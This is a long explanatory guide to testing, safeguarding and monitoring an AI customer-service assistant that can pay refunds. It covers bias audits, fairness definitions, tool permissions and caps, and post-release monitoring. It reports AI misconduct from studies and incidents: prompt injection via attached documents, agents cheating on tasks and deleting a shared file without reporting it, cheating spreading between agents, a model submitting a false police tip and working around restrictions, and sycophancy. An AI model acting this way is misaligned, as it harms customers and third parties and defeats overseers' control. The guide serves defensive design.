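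The same study shows why a test needs several names per group. On average, Google's Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Both names represented White men, so a test that used only Greg Baker would have made the effect of one name look like a difference between groups.

The requests also have to leave room for judgement. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, whatever the patient's race. A refund request that plainly meets the policy might be just as uninformative. A request like "The courier says he left it with a neighbour, but she hasn't seen it" would be a better test.

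Finally, the pairs should use many different requests, for the same reason that repeated runs can't replace new cases in a release test.

### Comparing groups of customers

Comparing how groups are treated requires knowing each customer's group and outcome. Comparing error rates also requires someone to judge what the right outcome was. The retailer knows which language a customer writes in but probably not the customer's ethnicity, and guessing it from a surname would put some people in the wrong group. Complaints are easy to count, but customers who struggle with English may complain less about the same treatment, so the counts are hard to interpret.

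Groups may also ask for different things, as in these made-up figures for refused requests:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 40 of 800 | 25 of 500 |
| Damaged goods | 80 of 200 | 200 of 500 |
| All requests | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) |

The assistant refuses 5% of late-parcel requests and 40% of damage claims in both languages. Its overall refusal rate is higher for Spanish speakers only because they made more damage claims. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a similar effect in safety tests, where some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. After adjusting for this, it still found refusal gaps of up to 1.16% for Llama-3-8B and 2.16% for Teuken, a European model.

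Adjusting can also hide unfairness. If the assistant tends to misread vague Spanish messages about late parcels as damage claims, comparing damage claims only with other damage claims would hide the problem the retailer is looking for.

### 2,000 prompts and 120 groups

Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three languages make 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 groups. A test set of 2,000 prompts has about 17 per group. Even if the assistant wrongly refused none of a group's 17 prompts, its true rate of wrongful refusals for that group could be as high as 16%. Telling a 10% refusal rate from a 15% one, with 80% power, takes about 680 prompts per group, or about 82,000 in all. If each group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about six of the 120 will look unusual by chance.

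The retailer could look at one attribute at a time, which would leave 1,000 prompts per sex and 400 per ethnic group, but it could then miss a fault that affects only older women who write in Spanish. A paired test is less limited because software can produce all 120 versions of each request. The 240,000 replies would be affordable, but writing a believable message from a 75-year-old in Spanish is harder than swapping a name.

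### What have recent audits found?

Recent audits that change only names have mostly found small differences or none. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points between groups.

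They also checked that their method could find bias by planting disparities in the triage rankings. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest gaps from zero. The retailer could check its own test the same way, by running it on a version of its assistant with a deliberately biased prompt.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models on 56 pain cases, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant after a weaker correction within one model's results, and all six favoured Black patients. Differences in pain ratings were tiny, but on the larger set of cases the data could only rule out gaps of more than about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. A gap of that size in refund rates would be serious,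 so the retailer needs the stricter release gate, which requires the test to rule out any gap above a chosen margin.

An average can also hide a problem that affects only some cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names associated with men or women. It found no overall difference in scores, but it did find differences for some combinations of model and job.

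**Names are only one signal of race.** *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice, with race signalled through names, dialect, earlier chat messages or an explicit label. Names usually had little effect on the average outcome, but dialect and labels often changed it. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals made favourable answers more likely for Black users and others made them less likely.

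*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a similar conflict in 24,000 responses from two smaller models. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing in a dialect such as African American English or Singlish reduced them almost to zero. A retailer that tests only names could therefore miss unequal treatment of customers who write differently. The retailer can hide names from the model, which rarely needs them to decide on a refund, but it can't hide how a customer writes.

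Models may also recognize that they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal every time. When the applications differed in quality as well, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned fairness. The retailer should therefore send each version of a request in a separate conversation.

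### Do bias benchmarks predict unequal treatment?

A bias benchmark is a public test set, often made up of questions that could lead a model to rely on a stereotype. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses a format in which a question might be: "An older customer and a younger one both rang about the app. Who couldn't work it?" There isn't enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Other questions include the missing fact, to check that the model uses it.

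Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 unanswerable questions, while 15 of its other answers fit the stereotype and 5 go against it. Its accuracy is 80%. Its bias score is the balance among those 20 other answers, (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5, multiplied by their share of all answers, 0.2, which gives 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that every answer fitted the stereotype, and −1 that every answer went against it.

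A good score on such a different task is weak evidence about refunds. Many other bias tests are even further from what customers see. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *BiasFreeBench* that most evaluations of bias-reduction methods compare the probabilities a model assigns to biased and unbiased text, rather than the replies people read.

Results also vary between realistic tasks. *VIBE* (2026) tested 12 models that respond to speech, using speakers of different genders and accents. On its measure, the average difference in answers between groups was about 2 for reviewing job candidates and about 14 for giving advice, and the ranking of the models changed from task to task. Gaps in refusal rates were much smaller than the largest gaps in content, so the retailer should also compare what the assistant offers and how well it explains its decisions.

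None of these studies compared benchmark scores with the treatment of real customers. Until somebody does, the retailer has little reason to rely on a supplier's bias score. Paired refund requests would test for unfair treatment more directly.

### Filters that react to identity

A customer may also get worse service because a content filter blocks an innocent message. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They flagged too many replies to hate speech and too many slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, but missed hatred in coded language. At least two of the services were 2023 versions. The paper also cites earlier research that found an association between features of African American English and hate-speech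 labels.

Newer filters show similar patterns. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three filters on sentences from the web and measured how often each flagged mentions of cisgender and transgender people:

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

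The rates are high because an older type of filter had already flagged every sentence in this comparison. The sentences about the two groups also differed in content, which could explain some of the gap. But two annotators read 500 sentences, chosen to include many disagreements, and would have kept 91.3% of what the three filters flagged.

The retailer can use a paired test to separate the effect of the identity word from that of the rest of the message. It could send its filter "I'm a man and this shirt doesn't fit" and "I'm a trans man and this shirt doesn't fit", then compare the scores.

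A filter's general accuracy is a poor guide to how fairly it treats people. WildGuard had fairly low error rates in Hu's benchmark, but it was the weakest of the dedicated filters in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which tested models on reclaimed slurs. Agreement between the models in that study and people was close to chance, and often below it.

### Which definition of fairness?

Suppose a fraud check catches 80% of fraudulent refund requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, in both of two groups. Each group makes 10,000 requests, but fraud is twice as common in group B:

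| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 200 | 400 |
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Honest requests flagged | 490 | 480 |
| Share of all requests flagged | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 40% |

The check is fair if fairness means equal error rates. It is unfair to group B if everyone should face the same chance of a flag, and unfair to group A if a flag should be equally reliable for everyone. Better software can't remove this conflict, because

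precision = recall × fraud rate / share flagged.

If the fraud rates differ, a check that catches at least some fraud can't have the same recall, share of requests flagged and precision in both groups. The retailer could equalise one of these by using a different threshold for each group, but identical requests from the two groups could then get different verdicts, which a paired test would count as unfair. The fraud rates may also be wrong if staff investigated group B more often in the past.

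Paired tests and group comparisons can also give conflicting results when a rule is the same for everyone. Suppose the retailer refuses damage claims without a photo, and older customers are less likely to send one. A paired test that changes only the customer's age would find no difference, while a group comparison would show more refusals for older people. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls different outputs for identical inputs "disparate treatment" and discrimination in outcomes "disparate impact". Someone has to decide, with legal advice, whether the photo rule is justified, given how much fraud it prevents and whether a phone call could replace the photo.

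Some people may be missing from the data. Customers who gave up on the chat leave no refusal to count, and a test with names for four ethnic groups can't show how the assistant treats a fifth. Tonneau and colleagues used millions of prompts but covered only Black and White users and two genders in the United States. None of the audits above tested how models treat a customer who mentions a disability.

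### The civil-rights groups and NIST

In March, 18 organisations sent NIST a letter arguing that its draft doesn't explain well enough how to test for discrimination. For high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment, they want NIST to recommend testing for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. They also ask for results broken down by protected group, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

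The National Fair Housing Alliance tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when a team chooses what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss the worst harms. People who read the raw data also found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these problems were.

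Six months earlier, the Leadership Conference's *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025) had similarly asked for explicit civil-rights safeguards in AI testing, in response to another NIST document.

NIST doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the coalition. When it released the draft, it said it didn't plan to publish the comments. It also acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and said it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of test. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, lists a task to remove references to "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is separate from the draft, but the task suggests that the coalition's requests may meet resistance.

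## What changes when the model can take actions?

Content filters, judges and groundedness checks all examine text. Once an assistant can send emails, change records or pay refunds, it can do harm before it writes any text for them to check. Suppose a customer tells the retailer's assistant that a parcel never came. The assistant looks up the order, requests a $90 refund through the payment system and replies, "I'm sorry about that. I've refunded $90 to your card." If the parcel did arrive, the refund is a mistake, but all three checks would probably pass the reply because it is polite, contains nobody else's data and matches the payment record.

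The model doesn't move the money itself. It writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out:

```
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "order": "48213",
  "amount": 90.00,
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The retailer's code can inspect this request and refuse it before any money moves.

### Instructions hidden in documents

People also have a reason to mislead an assistant that can pay refunds. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions in its input that were written by someone with no authority to give them. The instructions may come from the user, or from a document, web page or email that the model reads. For example, a customer might attach a courier's report that includes an instruction to approve the claim. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the report as a single sequence of text, and training does not reliably teach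 it which parts to obey.

The AI security company Gray Swan invited people to try such attacks on 13 leading models. According to its *Latest News* page, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts, and every model failed at least once. The results, published in March, are good evidence that determined people can succeed, but they don't show how often anyone will try to attack a shop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are still limited.

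Prompt injection ranks first in the current Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The list, released in August, draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Incident data carry only a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a community vote still counts for more, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security consultancy Citadelo. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third.

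Citadelo reports that the 2026 edition treats prompt injection as impossible to prevent, and tells teams to design systems assuming that an injection will succeed. The retailer should therefore work out how much money the assistant could pay out after a successful injection, and reduce that amount.

### Checks on a single refund

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition, recommends that the system carrying out an action, not the model, decide whether to allow it. It also recommends checking every request against the company's policy. For a refund, the first check is what the assistant is permitted to do at all.

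OWASP describes two common faults with permissions. In one, a tool that only needs to read data uses an account that can also change and delete it. In the other, a tool that serves one user has access to everybody's files. The retailer can limit its refund tool to the card that paid for the order, and its order search to the logged-in customer's orders. The customer's identity should come from the login session, because a message or an attachment could mislead the model about who is writing.

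Telling a model not to do something is a poor substitute for removing its permission to do it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more with instructions than without.

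Next, code validates the request against the retailer's records. The order must exist, belong to this customer and be in the stated currency. The amount must be above zero and satisfy

refund ≤ amount paid − refunds already made.

If a customer paid $120 and has already been refunded $90, the next refund can be at most $30. Code can check that limit and look up the delivery date, but no database records whether a vase arrived cracked, so a false damage claim can pass validation. The $100 refund cap limits the loss from each false claim.

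A dry run calculates what a request would do without doing it. The result might be "Refund $90 to the card ending 4417 and cancel the second parcel." If nobody asked to cancel the second parcel, code can stop the request. Otherwise, the real run should do exactly what the dry run showed, and stop if the order has changed since.

Some mistakes will pass all these checks, so the retailer also needs time to undo them. It could delay or record each kind of action as follows:

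| Action | Reversible step | If someone notices later |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Hold it as "pending" for two hours | Ask the customer to repay |
| Email | Keep it in an outbox for ten minutes | Send a correction |
| Address change | Keep the old address on file | Restore it, unless a parcel has left |

Most reported mistakes by AI agents seem to be recoverable. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17% as hard to recover from, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures.

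The last check is approval by a person, which the retailer requires for refunds above $100. OWASP recommends building the approval step into the tool that performs the action. If the payment tool waits for staff approval, the assistant can't pay the refund by skipping a step in the conversation. The approver should see the order record and the dry run as well as the assistant's explanation, since a hidden instruction could have influenced what the assistant wrote. Even then, the check depends on how carefully the approver reads them.

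Model-based checks such as RAIL Guard's still let too many unsafe calls through, so the refund tool needs coded limits as well. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat and found that one fixed policy at the tool call cut successful cheating by roughly 79%. A fixed policy can still miss cases because it covers only what its author thought to include.

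### Ten refunds of $90

Ten $90 refunds would each pass a $100 cap, but together they cost $900. Validation would stop most of them if they were all for one $120 order, but not if they were for ten separate orders, because each refund would be valid on its own. The retailer therefore has to check the sequence of refunds as well as each request.

One way to limit repeated refunds is to cap each customer's total, for example at $200 in 30 days without staff approval. Two $90 refunds would go through, but a third would bring the total to $270 and need approval. The payment system has to keep this total because the assistant may not have access to the customer's earlier conversations. It also has to check and update the total in a single operation, so that requests arriving together aren't all checked against the same outdated figure.

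A cap per customer doesn't stop a fault that affects many customers once each. If a flawed prompt makes the assistant refund $90 to 1,000 people whose parcels arrived on time, the retailer loses $90,000 even though no customer exceeds the $200 cap. A cap on total refunds would limit this loss. If the assistant normally pays out $800,000 a month, or about $1,100 an hour, the retailer could set the cap at $5,000 an hour. A fault that starts at 11 p.m. and goes unnoticed until 7 a.m. could then cost at most $40,000.

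An assistant can issue the same refund twice without anyone intending harm. If the connection fails after the payment system pays a refund but before it confirms this, the assistant may reasonably try again. Giving each refund a unique reference lets the payment system recognise the second request as a repeat and pay only once. Software can also limit how often the assistant calls any tool. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, warns that a manipulated model could call a service in a loop until the service stops responding.

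Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Changing a delivery address is routine, and so is replacing a lost parcel. But a replacement sent to an address added five minutes earlier deserves a closer look, so a retailer could require a fresh login or staff approval for it.

These limits will sometimes stop honest customers. After a snowstorm, thousands of late parcels could push refunds over the hourly cap, and a customer whose ten Christmas presents were lost on one lorry would exceed the $200 limit. So the system should send requests over a cap to staff instead of refusing them automatically. The retailer can test these rules before release by sending sequences of requests to a dummy payment system and checking the total refunded.

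### How often do agents cheat?

An agent can also misuse its permissions when nobody has tried to mislead it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on December 1, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The retailer's assistant would be doing something similar if it had to reduce the number of open complaints and did so by closing them without answering.

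The results varied enormously:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A score of 4% could mean that a model cheated occasionally in every scenario or every time in just one. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

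A retailer choosing a model needs results for both cheating and prompt injection, because a low cheating rate doesn't mean that a model resists injection. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the strongest against hidden instructions, according to Faisal. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the weakest, and attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time.

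Estimates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for it. Earlier audits of the cybersecurity benchmark that Kouremetis used found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs individually and found it in 37.1% of the successful runs that had no special instructions. The UK AI Security Institute counts as cheating any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules. It uses a language model to search the records and treats the figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

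Agents that share their work can pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents now shown an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty.

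Agents cheated often in these experiments even without an example to copy, so the rates may be lower in other settings. Still, if the retailer uses several agents that share notes, it should store refused requests where staff can read them and other agents can't.

### Claude on real websites

In October, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models had taken unintended actions outside a controlled test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The paper gives examples but no rate, so readers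 can't tell from it how often such actions occur.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a page on a police website about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

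Anthropic's instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). They didn't rule out submitting forms. Like a list of banned web addresses, a list of forbidden actions can't cover what its author didn't foresee. A browsing tool that could read pages but not send forms would have prevented the false tip to police. A content filter probably would have missed it, because the message was polite and contained no threat or insult.

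Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. For the same reason, the retailer's dry run should use a payment tool that can't make payments, rather than an instruction to stop before paying. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given.

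Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The evidence had been in the logs throughout, but recording an action doesn't help until a person or a program looks for it.

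Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing its training, but this only makes such behaviour less likely, while turning off access works immediately and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another control on its tests, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because that test was supposed to have internet access and the model used an ordinary form.

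The retailer can prepare a switch, similar to Anthropic's shutdown, that turns off refunds while the assistant keeps answering questions. Staff could then use the logs to find the affected refunds, cancel those still pending and decide which completed ones to try to recover.

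## What does monitoring after release catch, and what does it miss?

Monitoring works best on faults that change a number somebody already tracks, such as refunds per day. It often misses replies that are worse but still fluent, because they arrive on time and cause no software error. Nirujan and colleagues note that a model's performance can fall while its processor and memory figures look normal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of seven faulty changes to their products, and in most cases people noticed something odd before any automated check did.

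### Traces, samples and feedback

A trace is a record of the steps that software took to answer one request, such as searching the documents, calling the model and issuing a refund. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, lists the fields to store for each step. Several would be useful to the retailer:

| Field | Fault it could reveal |
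|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | A moving alias now points to a new version |
| Tokens in and out | Replies have suddenly become longer |
| Reason the model stopped | Replies are breaking off halfway |
| Tool called, and any error | Refund requests are failing |
| Conversation number | One customer has asked the same thing five times |

By default, these records leave out the customer's messages, the assistant's replies and the details of each tool call, because they may be sensitive. A default trace would show that the assistant called the refund tool, but not the refund amount or what the assistant told the customer. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping this content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

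To check the quality of the replies, the retailer could have an LLM judge grade a random 1% of the month's million conversations. That sample of 10,000 is large enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but it may miss a rare one. If a fault affects 100 of the million conversations, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them.

The judge can also change without notice, like any supplier's model. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations that stores the judge's name, its average scores and its alert rate after every run, and compares them with earlier runs. A drop in scores could still come from either the judge or the assistant. To find out which, the retailer could have the judge regrade the same 200 old conversations every week. Those conversations never change, so a lasting shift in their scores would suggest that the judge had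 changed.

Customers can report faults that no grader looks for, but few do. A participant in a NIST workshop, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Ratings also measure satisfaction, and customers can be satisfied with a mistake. A customer who gets a refund by mistake will probably press thumbs-up, and so will one who has been told, wrongly, that there are 30 days to return the headphones.

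### Measuring drift

Drift statistics compare recent traffic with an earlier period. One of the most common is the population stability index (PSI),

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

summed over categories. Suppose a snowstorm delays deliveries and the retailer's customers start asking about different things:

| Topic | Share in September | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
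|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 50% | 75% | 0.101 |
| Returns | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| Everything else | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |

The PSI is about 0.27. By convention, a value above 0.2 triggers an alarm, so this one would.

But the assistant may be making mistakes less often than before. Suppose it makes mistakes in 1% of conversations about late parcels, 3% of those about returns and 4% of the rest. Its overall error rate would have fallen from 2.2% to 1.6%, because a larger share of conversations are now about late parcels.

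Drift monitoring can also miss wrong answers. While last year's returns page was still in the retailer's document store, the assistant gave wrong answers, but customers kept asking the same questions in the same words, so the PSI for topics would have stayed near zero.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found real examples of harmless drift in data tables on bank customers, hospital patients and others. On four datasets, all five drift detectors easily told the new data from the old, but the model's accuracy did not fall meaningfully. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when a model's losses grow too large. That is closer to what the retailer wants to know, but somebody has to supply evidence of which answers were wrong.

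Drift figures also don't show what caused a change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, or a faulty link between two tables may have filled in zeros. The recorded data look much the same in both cases, but more people are likely to leave only in the first.

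The cause also affects how accurately the damage can be estimated. One method that Leest and colleagues tested assumes that the subscribers themselves have changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when the cause was a faulty link, which was worse than assuming no change at all (0.09). If the retailer's assistant suddenly sees many customers with no orders, somebody should check the order lookup before concluding that the shop has attracted new visitors.

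PSI can also rise by chance when samples are small, causing false alarms. If nothing has changed and the earlier period contains many items, the average PSI is roughly one less than the number of categories, divided by the number of new items. With ten categories and 50 new items, that is 9/50 = 0.18, close to the alarm level. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using census data on incomes. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 items a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200.

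The retailer has about 33,000 conversations a day, so this won't affect its overall figures. But if it releases a new version to 1% of customers, and 3% of them write in Spanish, it will have about ten Spanish conversations a day to check. A detector with few false alarms isn't necessarily better, either. In Singh's test, one called MMD raised almost none, but it also missed nearly all the drift Singh deliberately introduced.

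### Staged release, alerts and rollback

A staged release limits how many customers a fault reaches before somebody notices it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while watching delays, errors and customer feedback. If satisfaction falls or a smaller share of replies meets the rules, the team should roll back at once.

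For the retailer, 5% of traffic for 48 hours is about 3,300 conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations normally end in a refund, and a flawed prompt raises that rate by a third. The team would expect 33 refunds and see about 44. Chance alone would produce a number that high about one time in 25, so the team might reasonably wait for more data. At full traffic, refunds would rise from about 333 a day to 444, which is far outside chance variation, but by then the flaw would be causing about 111 extra refunds a day.

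Some faults also take longer than two days to appear. A customer who is wrongly told that the return period is 30 days may not send the headphones back for three weeks. By then the new version will have gone to everyone.

If the snow starts on the day of the release, comparing refunds with last week's would wrongly attribute the increase to the new prompt. Comparing the old and new versions over the same hours keeps the comparison fair, as long as the software assigns customers to them at random. Staged release comes from ordinary software engineering, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that little formal work has examined its use for models while traffic is drifting.

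An alert needs a threshold, a person who receives it and an agreed response. For example, if refunds pass 420 in a day, the engineer on call could turn off the refund tool before investigating. Rolling back the prompt doesn't correct answers that customers have already received, so the team also needs the traces to find out who was affected.

There is little evidence about how well monitoring after release works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' own claims. The tools mostly automate observation and alerts, but investigating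 and responding to problems still depend heavily on people.

### Three published failures

OpenAI's account describes a safety failure involving one model update. Anthropic's two accounts each describe a quality failure involving three changes, although a drop in quality could become a safety problem in a product that gives medical advice or moves money.

| Change | Kind | Days from release to fix |
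|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Safety | About 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Quality | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's replies, August 2025 | Quality | 8 |
| Faulty choice of words by Claude, August 2025 | Quality | About 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code, March 2026 | Quality | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | Quality | 15 |
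| Length limits in Claude Code, April 2026 | Quality | 4 |

The companies explained these cases after users had complained, so the table isn't a random sample and can't include faults that nobody noticed.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so the company treats the episode as a safety matter.

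The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went with the favourable results and released the update.

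The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. A retailer that tuned its assistant on customer ratings could have the same problem with refunds.

By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, then started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

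In August 2025, Anthropic's models got worse for some users, although nobody had changed the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run them.

Starting on August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. A second bug, which began on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third bug came from new code for choosing each next word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but removing it exposed a deeper fault in a compiler, the software that prepares code for the chips.

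Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try out changes, and releases to a small group first. None of this caught the bugs. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its final answers could still pass. Even without these problems, the 0.8% rate would have been hard to detect. If the retailer had run 300 single-request test conversations, only two or three would have gone to the wrong servers.

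An average also understated how badly some users were affected, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual complaints, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports contradictory. Afterwards, Anthropic developed tests that better separate working systems from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. A retailer can run a similar test by sending a fixed set of questions through its live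 assistant every hour.

The following spring, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline this time to three changes to the product.

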